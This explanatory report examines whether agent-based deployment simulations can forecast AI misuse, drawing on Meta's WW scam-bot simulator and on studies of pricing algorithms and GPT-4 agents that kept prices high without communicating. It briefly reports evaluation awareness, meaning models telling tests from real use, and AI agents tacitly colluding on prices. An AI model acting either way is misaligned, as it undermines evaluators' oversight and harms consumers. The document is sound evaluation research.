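# Can agent-based simulations of a deployment ecosystem reveal misuse before an AI model ships?

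## What a deployment simulation contains and what it has to predict

A deployment simulation is a computer model of the setting in which a developer plans to release an AI system. Simulated users, some of them hostile, interact with the system through simulated platforms and businesses. Researchers let these actors behave freely and watch for misuse and for harms that no single actor intended.

Developers have a reason to simulate a deployment because a new AI system has no users yet. Evidence about its misuse has to come from the record of older models, from experts or from simulation. The record of older models leaves out anything that only the new one can do. Experts may describe a threat well but have little basis for estimating how often it will occur. Even for harms already under way, data are limited. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found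 ample documentation that people use AI for fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, but little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that new behaviours can emerge in AI agents, which plan and act through software tools, and that these behaviours are hard to anticipate before deployment.

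### The actors and how they interact

The deployment ecosystem consists of the AI system, its users, its adversaries and the intermediaries between them. Suppose a company is about to release a model that writes text and makes pictures. One user is a landlord who wants a description of a flat, and one adversary is a fraudster who wants 200 adverts for flats that do not exist. The intermediaries include an app developer who built a listing tool on the model, an agency that sells the tool to landlords, the property site that carries the adverts, and a moderator who removes adverts that visitors report. A renter who loses a deposit to the fraudster may never have used the model, so a simulation of only the company's customers would miss the loss.

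An agent-based simulation is a computer model in which many separate actors follow rules or learned behaviour, and their interactions produce the overall outcome. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) uses the example of a flock of starlings, which has no leader and takes its shape from each bird responding to its neighbours. Social scientists have used the method since the early 1970s, when Thomas Schelling modelled how neighbourhoods segregate.

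To simulate the property site, a researcher would create the actors, give each a goal and some resources, and fix what each can observe. The fraudster can see which of his adverts survive, for instance, while the moderator sees only reported adverts and does not know who wrote them. In each round, every actor acts on what it can see, which changes what the others see in the next round. A fraudster whose adverts are removed rewords them, and a moderator with too many reports falls behind. After some hundreds of rounds, the researcher measures an outcome for the whole system, such as deposits lost per week, that arises from the actors' interactions and was not set in advance. Because chance affects the outcome, the researcher repeats the run many times and reports the spread.

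A simulation can match real totals without getting individual behaviour right. Larooij and Törnberg point out that an agent-based model offers a sufficient explanation of a pattern, never a necessary one, because different sets of individual behaviour can produce the same total. A simulation might reproduce last year's fraud losses even though its fraudsters behave unlike real ones, and then fail as soon as the AI model or the moderation changes.

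Builders can specify an actor's behaviour in three ways. The oldest is to write rules by hand, such as "if the site removes two adverts, change the photograph". Rules take few resources and anyone can inspect them, but the actor does only what its author thought of, and critics have long complained that such models reflect the modeller's intuitions more than any data. The second way is to train a bot from examples or by reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, such as one point for each advert still online after a day. A trained bot may find tactics that its builder did not foresee, but it may also find flaws that exist only in the simulation.

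The third way is the language-model agent, a simulated actor whose choices and words come from a large language model given a role and a goal. It can write the advert, answer the renter's suspicious questions and cope with situations nobody scripted. But Larooij and Törnberg note that researchers can hardly trace why a language model gave a particular output, that the same input can produce different outputs, and that models playing members of a social group tend to produce exaggerated stereotypes. Simulating misuse is also difficult because developers train most commercial models to refuse harmful requests, and a simulated fraudster may well refuse to do things that a real one would do.

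### Misuse, emergent harm and model misbehaviour

Misuse is the use of an AI system by a person or group to do harm or to break the rules of its use. The 200 false adverts are misuse. Emergent harm arises from the interaction of many actors, none of whom need intend it. If thousands of honest landlords polish their listings with the same model, all listings may begin to read alike, which makes fraud easier because renters can no longer spot a fake by its clumsy phrasing. Model misbehaviour is undesired output or action by the model itself, whatever the user intended, such as telling a landlord that it has looked up the legal rent limit when it has not. Bengio and colleagues sort risks in a similar way, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, though their last category also includes effects as broad as changes in the labour market.

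A method that forecasts one of these may not help forecast the others. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an older OpenAI model, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted the undesired replies. This tests the unreleased model directly, but the conversations contain only the older model's users and what they said to it, so no new fraudsters can appear. A simulated population has the opposite weakness if its builders put great effort into the fraudsters but use a crude substitute for the model.

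The categories also overlap. When a user asks for a forbidden picture and the model supplies it, that is both misuse by the user and misbehavior by the model. Williams and colleagues count forbidden sexual content and deception about tool use in the same study. A count of bad outputs does not measure how many people tried to get them.

### Possibility, comparison and rate

A possibility claim is a finding that a harm can occur under stated conditions. It needs one run in which the harm occurs and some reason to think the conditions could hold outside the simulation. Such evidence is easy to get and often valuable, since a developer who learns of a new kind of fraud can act on it without knowing how common it will be. But a harm that never appears in the simulation may still appear in the world. If 100,000 independent simulated conversations contain no case of some behaviour, its rate in the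 simulated population could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000 (at 95 percent confidence). That limit applies to the real population only so far as the two populations are alike.

A comparative claim is a finding that a harm will be more common under one model or design than under another. To support it, the researcher has to run the same population under both, enough times to tell the difference from chance, and then check that changing the doubtful assumptions doesn't reverse the result.

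A rate claim is a forecast of how often a harm will occur after release, and it demands the most. A simple formula makes the reason visible. Let *N* be the number of users in a week, *a* the average number of harmful attempts per user, *s* the share of attempts that the model fulfils, and *d* the share of those that get past the intermediaries and do damage. The expected number of harms is

*H* = *N* × *a* × *s* × *d*.

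Suppose there are a million users and one attempt per thousand users each week. If the model fulfils a fifth of attempts and the site lets through a tenth of the results, *H* is 20 a week. If there are actually five attempts per thousand users, *H* is 100. Laboratory tests of the model mainly help estimate *s*. The other factors depend on people and businesses, and a claim about the rate needs real data on all of them, then a check against what happened after release.

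Claims that compare two models are more reliable than claims about rates. If a second model fulfils a tenth of attempts instead of a fifth, it produces half the harm whatever the values of *N*, *a* and *d*, because they cancel. This holds only if everyone behaves the same way towards both models. If word spreads that the second one makes more convincing photographs, more fraudsters will use it, *a* will rise, and the second model may produce more harm than the first.

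*X-AgentRed* (2026) tests AI agents inside a simulated ecosystem of 30 services and 914 tools. For each agent, a language model acting as an attacker devises 250 scenarios, and the score is the percentage that end in confirmed harm. Because every scenario is designed to elicit harm, the score does not estimate what share of ordinary sessions would go wrong. It can show that harm is possible, and it may also support cautious comparisons between agents. Caution is needed because each configuration was run only once.

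### Realism, validity and the baseline

The modelling literature usually judges a simulation by its operational validity, meaning whether its outputs are accurate enough for the purpose it serves. Larooij and Törnberg take this definition from the simulation researcher Sargent in their review of validation practice, and add that realism as such is neither achievable nor desirable, since every model leaves things out. A simulation can therefore be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. For example, the model of the property site might rank two reporting systems correctly but be useless for deciding how many fraud investigators to hire.

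*WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes platform realism, which is how closely the simulated system matches the real one, from user realism, which is how closely simulated people match real ones. The paper draws this distinction for WW, a simulation that Facebook built on its own platform code. A test copy of the property site that runs the site's actual software has high platform realism, but its user realism is low if its simulated fraudsters never get bored, run out of money or move to a rival site. Such a simulation could still expose a broken reporting button, but it could not be used to estimate how much fraud to expect.

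The AI system under test may recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and this may change how it behaves. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Unconvincing simulated people can therefore distort the evidence about how the model behaves, as well as the evidence about how people behave.

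Finally, a forecast has to beat a baseline, which is a simple prediction made without the simulation. For a new version of an existing model, the obvious baseline is the last model's rate. Suppose the old model produced some harm 10 times in 100,000 conversations, the simulation forecasts 30 for the new one, and the true figure turns out to be 12. The simulation is wrong by a factor of 2.5 and the baseline by a factor of 1.2. But the simulation correctly predicted an increase, which the baseline cannot do because it always predicts no change. Williams and colleagues therefore score direction and rate separately.

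This baseline is hard to beat. In their forecast for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues did better than the previous model's rate in only 11 of 20 categories and no better on average across the categories, in part because many rates had barely changed. When a product offers something wholly new, there is no previous rate to use. Developers would most want a forecast in that case, but would also find its accuracy hardest to judge.

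### Other tests, and the European code

Benchmarks score a model on a fixed set of tasks, without a population that reacts to the answers. In red-teaming, people or programs act as attackers and deliberately search for failures, which finds bad cases but doesn't show how common they are. Staged release gives the system to a limited group of real people first, which shows how they actually behave but exposes them to real harm. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) places benchmarks and adversarial testing at the level of the model, and staged release and "forecasts and simulations" at the level of the wider system, where harm can emerge from interaction. It also warns that simulating human participants was then too immature a method to support responsible decisions about AI development. The methods can also be combined, as in *X-AgentRed*, which does red-teaming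 inside a simulation.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists simulation among the methods for evaluating AI models. The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed the part on safety and security. That part, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only the most advanced models. Measure 3.2 commits signatories to evaluate these models. Its examples of methods include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and "human uplift studies, model organisms, simulations, and/or proxy evaluations for classified materials". Companies may therefore use simulation but do not have to, and the glossary does not define the term.

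The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The code does not require companies to make rate claims. Measure 3.4 requires them to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate". The code is stricter about evaluations, which must have external validity, meaning that the results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. A company can support this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. This definition covers the model but not the people around it. For them, Appendix 3 requires evaluators to match the relevant misuse actors' skill in drawing out what the model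 can do, and to match the tools and software of its expected use. It sets no standard for how often simulated people should attempt misuse.

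## Facebook's simulated scammers on its real platform code

In 2020 Facebook, now Meta, described WW, a simulator in which bots play the users of a social network, including scammers. WW tests a social network rather than an AI model, but any developer simulating a deployment would also have to choose which parts of the ecosystem to reproduce exactly and which to imitate. WW's builders used the real platform and simulated only its users.

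Ahlgren and colleagues, who built WW, call the general method Web-Enabled Simulation. WW runs on Facebook's own code, which is several hundred million lines long, whereas a conventional simulation would use a simplified model of the site. When one bot sends another a friend request, the request passes through the same server software as a real person's would. If a bot finds a loophole, it very probably exists in the product too, and engineers can fix it, whereas a loophole in a simplified model might be the modeller's mistake.

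### Bots, actions and the mechanism

A bot in WW is a test account that a program controls. The simplest bots choose at random from a fixed set of actions. According to IPS News' *Facebook is creating a network filled with bad bots*, the engineers also wrote rules for some bots, trained others to imitate patterns in anonymised data about real users, and trained still others by reinforcement learning.

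An action is anything a bot does that may change the state of the platform, such as sending a message, while an observation only reads the state. The two can be hard to separate. Opening a message for the first time also marks it as read, so Ahlgren and colleagues split this step into an action, which happens once, and an observation, which the bot can repeat. A bot that only observes can work on real data without affecting anyone, but engineers have to keep a bot that acts away from real people, in part by giving it an artificial network of friends. They also have to keep the bots out of the company's usage statistics and stop them from slowing down or crashing the real site.

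All of the bots' actions and observations pass through a layer of software called the mechanism. It can forbid an action, limit how often a bot takes it, or hide information from the bot. This helps separate bots from real users, and engineers don't have to rewrite the bots whenever the platform's code changes. Engineers can also use the mechanism to test a product change without modifying the platform. For example, they can set a limit of 20 friend requests a day in the mechanism and compare how the bots fare with and without it. Changing the platform would mean rebuilding the software for every variant, which can take hours.

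Finally, a monitor records what the bots do and what happens to them. Researchers need this record to measure community-wide outcomes, such as the number of messages sent, which no single bot could observe.

The bots call the real platform's back-end code directly, bypassing its user interface. WW could therefore reveal that a stranger can message a teenager, but it could not reproduce a scam that works because a fake page looks like a bank's.

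### The scammer and its targets

Ahlgren and colleagues illustrate the method with a scam, leaving out technical details that would help real scammers. The simulation has a scammer bot and one or more target bots. The target bots follow fixed rules that represent the behavior of likely victims. The scammer bot is rewarded for finding suitable targets, and it uses reinforcement learning over many runs to work out which sequences of actions lead to them.

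Meanwhile, a computer search varies the mechanism's settings and scores each setting by how badly the scammer does. The engineers can run many simulations in parallel and average the scores. Ahlgren and colleagues call this automated mechanism design. In *Facebook builds bots so it can watch how they harass each other* (Smith, 2020), the Facebook researcher Mark Harman compares it to city planning, where planners simulate traffic and then try out speed bumps.

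The search looks for mechanisms that keep both the scammer's average reward and the inconvenience to ordinary users low, but these aims can conflict. Forbidding all messages between strangers might bring the scammer's reward close to zero, but it would inconvenience users far too much for a social network. The search therefore proposes candidate mechanisms, and a human developer decides whether to adopt one.

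This approach can prevent scams without detecting scammers. Hiding likely victims from strangers hampers a scammer even if no one has identified him, so the protection doesn't depend on using a classifier to identify fraudulent accounts, which will sometimes produce errors.

Real scammers would adapt to the new mechanism, however. A bot trained under the old rules may do badly under the new ones only because it has had no time to adapt, and then the measured *R*(*m*) is too low. Ahlgren and colleagues propose evolving the two sides together, so that scammer bots learn to defeat each new mechanism while the search continues for a better one. They listed this as an open problem in 2020.

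### Social testing

WW can also find software faults that appear only when people interact. An ordinary test follows one user's path through the product, and engineers usually keep test users apart because contact between them makes results erratic. Ahlgren and colleagues describe a different approach, social testing, in which test users interact on purpose and engineers check the outcome for the community, often as a percentage rather than a pass or fail. For example, a code change might leave every button working but delay notifications, so that people answer one another less. The single-user tests would all pass even though the number of messages had dropped.

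Such tests may need very little realism in their simulated users. For Messenger, the engineers found that they could detect some faults of this kind by having bots regularly message one another, regardless of what the bots wrote.

Ahlgren and colleagues analysed the most impactful bugs that had reached the live product and classed up to 25 percent of them as social. At least 10 percent of these social bugs had a suitable automated oracle, a rule that lets a computer decide whether a test has passed. If the share of social bugs was the full 25 percent, WW could automatically check for at least 2.5 percent of the most impactful bugs. That share is modest, but it may have been valuable to a company whose engineers made over 100,000 code changes a week. The figures cover software faults, so they don't measure how well WW finds scams.

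### What low user realism costs

Ahlgren and colleagues acknowledge that scams are a harder case than Messenger, because engineers designing protections against bad actors need reasonably faithful simulated scammers and simulated targets that respond as normal users do. The published example falls short because its reward counts suitable targets, while a real scammer wants money. He also has to consider how long each victim takes, how many accounts he will lose, and whether he would do better on another service. Reinforcement learning trains a bot to take whichever route the reward favours, which may not be the one a real scammer would choose. Ahlgren and colleagues note, for instance, that a bot could succeed by contacting people faster than any human can.

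This can distort a comparison between two designs. Suppose the scammer bot finds 40 targets per run under the present rules and 10 under a new limit on messages to strangers, a fall of 75 percent. If only 30 percent of real scams begin with such a message and the rest begin with adverts, the limit will prevent at most 22.5 percent of scams, and fewer if the scammers it blocks start buying adverts. The simulated result is right about the direction of the effect but exaggerates its size more than threefold.

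Harman told VentureBeat in July 2020 that the bots did not need to model particular users, only to share the "high-level statistical properties" of real users. Matching those properties may be enough for Messenger, but it is weak evidence about scammers because they are rare. If one account in a thousand belongs to a scammer, a simulated population can match the average numbers of messages and friend requests almost perfectly while its scammers behave nothing like real ones. Mike Cook, an AI researcher outside the project, told VentureBeat that having bots roam a copy of the network and "press buttons" is a great way to find bugs. He compared the project to testing AI-designed games, where researchers must accept that they cannot model human behaviour and have to focus on what they can measure.

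It is also unclear whether the bots ever discovered a new kind of scam. Smith reported that Facebook was training them on behaviour it had already seen, though they might later learn to do things it had not. Harman said that reinforcement learning could "in theory" produce such behaviour, and that the bots had already done some strange things. He declined to describe them because he did not want to tip off scammers. His reason is a fair one, but it leaves outsiders with no example to examine. (Researchers have since simulated fraud with language-model agents.)

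### From research project to testing tool

Early accounts differ on how much Facebook was already using WW. In the spring of 2020, Ahlgren and colleagues wrote that they were using it to improve the detection of bad actors. In July, *A Facebook-scale simulator to detect harmful behaviors* (Facebook, 2020) described the project as in "a research-only stage" and outlined plans to test protections on bots before introducing them on the real site. Harman hoped that WW would be in use within months. A year later, the abstract of a talk by Harman and Gucevska (2021), *Testing Facebook's WW Simulation System*, still described WW as a system that Facebook "is building".

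By the summer of 2022 Meta was using WW to test its defences. *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (Tuli, Bojarczuk and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that turns records of real moderation into tests. In one test, a bot posts a live video and a second bot reports it for unauthorised sales. The platform has to create a job for a moderator, played by a third bot. The moderator bot answers "delete", and the test passes if the platform then deletes the video. The tool started from about 3 million logged data points, generated 2,464 candidate tests and kept the 39 with the most reliable results. In this part of the system, it raised the average share of violation types covered by Meta's tests from 3.5 to 24.1 percent.

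This is the closest Meta's published work on WW comes to a comparison with real abuse, but it still falls some way short. Each test uses the platform's past action as the expected result, which assumes the moderators were right. Each test also starts from a user's report, so unreported scams produce no tests. These limits matter little for the tool's purpose, which is to alert engineers when a code change breaks an existing defence. It found real bugs, and its operational validity for that purpose looks good, but it does not estimate how much abuse there will be.

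Meta also used WW to build large populations of test users. In *Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations*, Alshahwan, Blasi and colleagues (2024) describe the Test Universe, a private imitation of Facebook, Instagram and Messenger in which more than 80,000 simulated users post, comment and send messages every day. Employees can take over one of these users to try a new feature among the others. Meta released the Test Universe in November 2022, and by August 2023 over 21,000 employees had claimed a test user.

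Each simulated user has a persona that specifies how often it uses each feature. To test Facebook's marketplace, for example, engineers might have 10 percent of the population list goods frequently. This works well for testing, but such a population cannot forecast the rate of a behaviour because an engineer has already chosen that rate.

Alshahwan and colleagues ran automated tests on ten versions of five apps and found 560 distinct crashes when the test users had a history of posts and friendships, against 260 when they had blank accounts, an increase of 115 percent. Facebook's Android app accounted for 266 of the 300 additional crashes, while the other four apps had increases of between 21 and 29 percent. The increase in every app is good evidence that testing with a more realistic population finds more software faults. A successful scam is harder to recognize than a crash, however, because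 it may look like an ordinary sale.

Meta appears never to have published a comparison of a misuse forecast from WW with real abuse. In 2020 Ahlgren and colleagues listed predicting real-world outcomes as an open problem, and *Measurement challenges for cyber cyber digital twins* (2021) still treated validating WW's results as a research challenge. Meta could have recorded WW's prediction of how much a new protection would reduce scams, introduced the protection for a random half of users, and published the predicted and actual reductions without revealing how the protection worked. It may have done something similar internally, but without a published result there is no basis for trusting WW's simulated scammers to predict the size of an effect, let alone the number of scams.

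### The later record of scams

Scams remained common on Meta's platforms. In November 2025 Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* cited internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods, and estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion scam adverts a day. In the same article, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents gave "a selective view" and that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months. The fall is encouraging, but user reports don't include scams that users fail to recognize.

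This record doesn't show whether WW works. The Reuters figures cover paid advertising, but the published example is about a scammer who searches the network for targets. Meta has not disclosed whether it simulated advertisers in WW, or which protections it adopted because of the simulations. No one knows how many scams there would have been without WW.

To forecast the harm from scams, a simulation would have to model the company as well as the scammers. PPC Land's *Meta charged suspected fraudsters premium rates while earning billions from scam ads* reports that Meta banned advertisers only when it was at least 95 percent certain of fraud, and charged suspected fraudsters below that threshold higher prices. The number of scams that reach users therefore depends partly on a commercial decision by the platform. Automated mechanism design, as Ahlgren and colleagues describe it, weighs the scammer's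 success against the inconvenience to normal users but leaves out the company's revenue. It could therefore find an effective protection that the company rejects as too expensive.

In October 2026 Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over its approach to scam adverts (Washenko, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta over its approach to scam ads*). On 3 December the European Union told the company to overhaul its handling of such adverts or face a possible fine (ABC News, 2026, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*). The European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not adequately assessed how widely scam adverts could spread, how much harm they could do, or which tactics fraudsters use repeatedly (Faisal, 2026, *EU Puts Meta on Notice Over AI Scam Ads*). Those tactics include AI-generated content in which public figures appear to have profited from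 an investment. Facebook's 2020 bot could hardly have revealed that tactic, because it was trained on scams Facebook had already seen and never handled pictures or pages.

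## Pricing algorithms that learned to collude in simulation, and the field evidence

Meta never published a comparison of its simulated scams with real ones, but economists have compared simulated pricing software with real pricing software. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reported that simulated sellers learned to charge high prices without communicating. Other economists then looked for the same effect at German petrol stations.

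High prices of this kind are an emergent harm, because they can arise without any firm intending to form a cartel. Each firm wants software that raises its own profit, and customers end up paying more. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so it may not cover software that learns to set high prices by trial and error.

### The pricing game and the learning rule

In the basic version of the simulation, two firms sell similar products. In each period, both set their prices at the same time. A formula then determines how many customers buy each product, with more choosing the cheaper one and some buying neither. Each firm earns its price minus its unit cost on every sale.

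Calvano and colleagues calculated two benchmark prices for this market. At the competitive price, neither firm could earn more in a single period if it alone changed its price. The monopoly price would maximise the firms' joint profit. Each firm could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price.

The firms set prices by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each firm's program keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the firms could have charged in the last period (225 rows) and a column for each price it could charge now. The entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates the present and future profit from charging price *a* after last period's prices *s*. After each period the program updates the entry it has just used:

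new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*π* + *δ* × best *Q* in the next row]

Here *π* is the profit just earned, *δ* is the weight on future profit, and *α* is the speed of learning. In the main experiment, *α* was 0.15 and *δ* was 0.95. Suppose an entry is 6.00, the firm earns 0.32, and the best entry in the next row is 6.40. The term in square brackets is 0.32 + 0.95 × 6.40 = 6.40, and the entry moves 15 percent of the way towards it, to 6.06.

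At first the program picks prices at random. Over time it experiments less and more often chooses the price with the highest entry in the current row. Calvano and colleagues ended a run when neither firm's preferred price in any row had changed for 100,000 periods, and they ran each setting 1,000 times.

### The profit-gain index

To measure how far the firms had moved from competition towards monopoly, Calvano and colleagues used the profit gain:

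Δ = (*π* − *π*ᴺ) / (*π*ᴹ − *π*ᴺ)

In this formula, *π* is a firm's average profit once its behaviour has settled, *π*ᴺ is its profit at the competitive price, and *π*ᴹ is its profit at the monopoly price. An index of 0 means full competition, and 1 means a perfect cartel.

In the basic market, the unit cost is 1, the competitive price is about 1.473 and the monopoly price is about 1.925. The demand formula gives each firm a profit of 0.2230 at the competitive price and 0.3375 at the monopoly price. If both firms charge 1.78, each earns 0.3230, so Δ = (0.3230 − 0.2230) / (0.3375 − 0.2230) = 0.87. Δ is 87 percent even though the price is only 68 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, because profit changes little near the monopoly price.

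Across a wide range of learning speeds and amounts of experimentation, the average profit gain was between 70 and 90 percent. In the main experiment it was 85 percent with two firms, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. The gain fell to 71 percent when one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's, and below 60 percent when a firm entered and left the market at random.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, since the programs might simply have failed to learn. To test this, Calvano and colleagues cut *δ*, the weight the programs gave to future profit, to 0.35, and the profit gain dropped to 16 percent. Programs with no memory of past prices also priced fairly competitively. If the high prices had come from a simple failure to learn, these changes should not have lowered them so much.

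Calvano and colleagues also forced one firm to cut its price for a single period. From 1.78, the most profitable cut is to about 1.61, which raises the firm's profit that period by about 10 percent. The rival then cut its own price to about 1.54, and in most cases both firms returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. On average, the price cut reduced the first firm's total discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent. Over all sessions, the rival's response made the cut unprofitable more than 95 percent of the time. They took this punishment as the mark of genuine collusion.

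### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time, and advanced pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the price data in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study how stations' margins changed, meaning the gap between the retail price and the wholesale cost of fuel.

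No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the economists inferred it from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary article by two of them, describes the method. They measured how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. They classed a station as an adopter if the sharpest shifts in at least two of these four measures fell within the same four weeks. About 20 percent of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017. None of the measures is the price level, so the classification does not presuppose an effect on prices.

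Stations that adopted the software may differ from others in ways that also affect margins, such as having better managers. To account for this, the economists used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a sign that the brand's head office supported the software. A head office's decision should have little to do with the manager of any one station. The results would still be misleading if brands changed their general pricing policy when they introduced the software.

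By this estimate, adopting pricing algorithms raised margins by roughly 15 percent on average, but stations without a local competitor had no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and were then almost 40 percent higher than in markets where none had.

The size of the average effect is less certain than the pattern across markets. An earlier draft of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) used three measures instead of four, classed about 30 percent of stations as adopters and estimated an average increase of 9 percent. Both versions found no increase for monopolists and a large one where all competitors adopted.

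### How well the two fit

The simulation would lead us to expect this pattern. Software that learns to keep prices high through collusion needs a rival that does the same, and a station with no competitor has none. If the software had only helped stations predict demand or follow wholesale costs, monopolists should also have gained. Clark and Ershov also report that where all stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price increase. That resembles the punishment in the simulation, but also ordinary price matching.

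The sizes of the increases are harder to compare, because Calvano and colleagues modelled a generic market and did not fit it to petrol. In the worked example, each firm's margin rises by 65 percent, from 0.473 to 0.78, compared with almost 40 percent in Germany. To calculate a profit gain for a German town, one would need its competitive and monopoly profits, which cannot be worked out from price data alone.

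The field study also lacks data on how the pricing software worked. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one outside developer, a2i Systems. If competitors use the same program, its design could keep prices high without any independent learning. Clark and Ershov acknowledge that they could not observe which program each station used, and that there was no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any software firm or petrol brand. The German data are therefore stronger evidence that pricing algorithms can raise prices, as they did in simulation, than that they do so by independently learning to collude.

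Most adopting stations had changed their behaviour by the end of 2017, about three years before the simulation was published, so it was not strictly a forecast. Still, Calvano and colleagues did not use German margins to build their model, so the agreement between the two is informative.

### Learning time and the choice of algorithm

With typical settings, the simulated firms needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which would take about 16 years for a station that changed its price every ten minutes. Assad and colleagues found in the 2021 draft that margins began to rise about a year after all stations in a market had adopted algorithmic pricing. They interpreted the delay as a sign of learning, but the learning process in the simulation would take far longer than a year.

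Calvano and colleagues had two replies. Profits began to rise well before behaviour settled, and a firm could train its program in a simulated market before using it in a real one. They tested the second idea by pairing trained programs with new partners. The profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, so most of what a program had learned was useful only with its old partner. The programs then recovered most of the lost gain in less than a tenth of the original learning time, so prior training was still somewhat useful.

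Faster algorithms are a better answer. The critical review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes experiments in which deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, learned to collude faster than classical Q-learning, although at somewhat lower profits. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used another modern algorithm and let it set any price instead of choosing from a list. The successful runs again showed high prices backed by punishment.

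A second objection is that the result may depend on the learning rule. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites work in which Q-learning programs did not collude if they kept experimenting enough, and notes that there is little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices. The economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices fell to the competitive level when short-sighted programs also learned from the profits that other prices would have earned. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious* that programs which learn only from the prices they actually charge, and experiment at random, do learn genuine collusion. They defend the original experiment but concede that the algorithm's design matters. A regulator who doesn't know which algorithms firms use cannot tell from these simulations how many markets will have high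 prices.

### Doubts about the punishment

In the newest criticism, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) accept that prices end up high but dispute the explanation. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the same market. Prices settled on average 67 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, much as in the original experiment. When they forced one program to cut its price, its rival again cut its own price before both prices recovered.

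But in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival also cut its price after a forced price *increase*. A firm defending a cartel has no obvious reason to punish a partner for charging more. In nine out of ten pairs, the programs returned to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from every possible starting point. The return to high prices after a cut is therefore weak evidence that the programs had learned to deter cuts in particular.

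Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best plan for each program against its partner's fixed behaviour, and found that it would have earned 17.5 percent more on average than the program did. A single price cut usually did not raise profit, as Calvano and colleagues had found, but a longer sequence of well-chosen prices often did, and the programs had never tried one. In five pairs trained until their behaviour was stable, as in the original experiment, the average gain was smaller, at 10.4 percent.

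This is strong evidence against the punishment explanation for this type of program, but it may not apply to others. Frick's algorithm may have learned punishments that deter price cuts, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso leave open whether programs based on neural networks do too.

The explanation for high prices matters when regulators choose a remedy. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing algorithms in simulation before firms use them, and flag any that keep prices high by responding to price cuts. That test could miss a pair of programs that keep prices high without deterring price cuts. Measuring prices directly would catch the pair, but only if the test included the right partners. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired trained programs with unfamiliar ones and stopped them from learning further, prices fell to 13 percent of the way from the competitive to the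 monopoly level. A regulator who tested each program against a standard opponent might therefore miss the problem.

### Language models as price-setters

The objection about learning time is much weaker for language models, which don't need a long training period in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for each firm in nearly the same market. Before setting each period's price, the model received up to 100 periods of data on prices and its own sales and profits, along with notes it had written to itself. The researchers instructed it to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also a computer program.

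Fish and colleagues tested two sets of instructions that an honest shopkeeper might write. They ran the market 21 times with each set, for 300 periods per run. One set repeated that the model should pursue profit, while the other added that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Prices rose above the competitive level with both, but the first set led to much higher prices, with profits close to the monopoly level.

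To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues returned to early points in the runs and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices than it had with its own notes. This is good evidence that concern about a price war can raise prices, but it is probably only part of the explanation, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans mentioned one.

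Fish and colleagues also found high prices when they gave the firms unequal demand, used different kinds of pricing agent, or replaced GPT-4 with the much newer GPT-5.2. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies nevertheless use nearly identical agents in highly stylised markets, while real firms differ. Firms can also collude by dividing up markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on an earlier experiment in which language-model firms selling several products did this without communicating.

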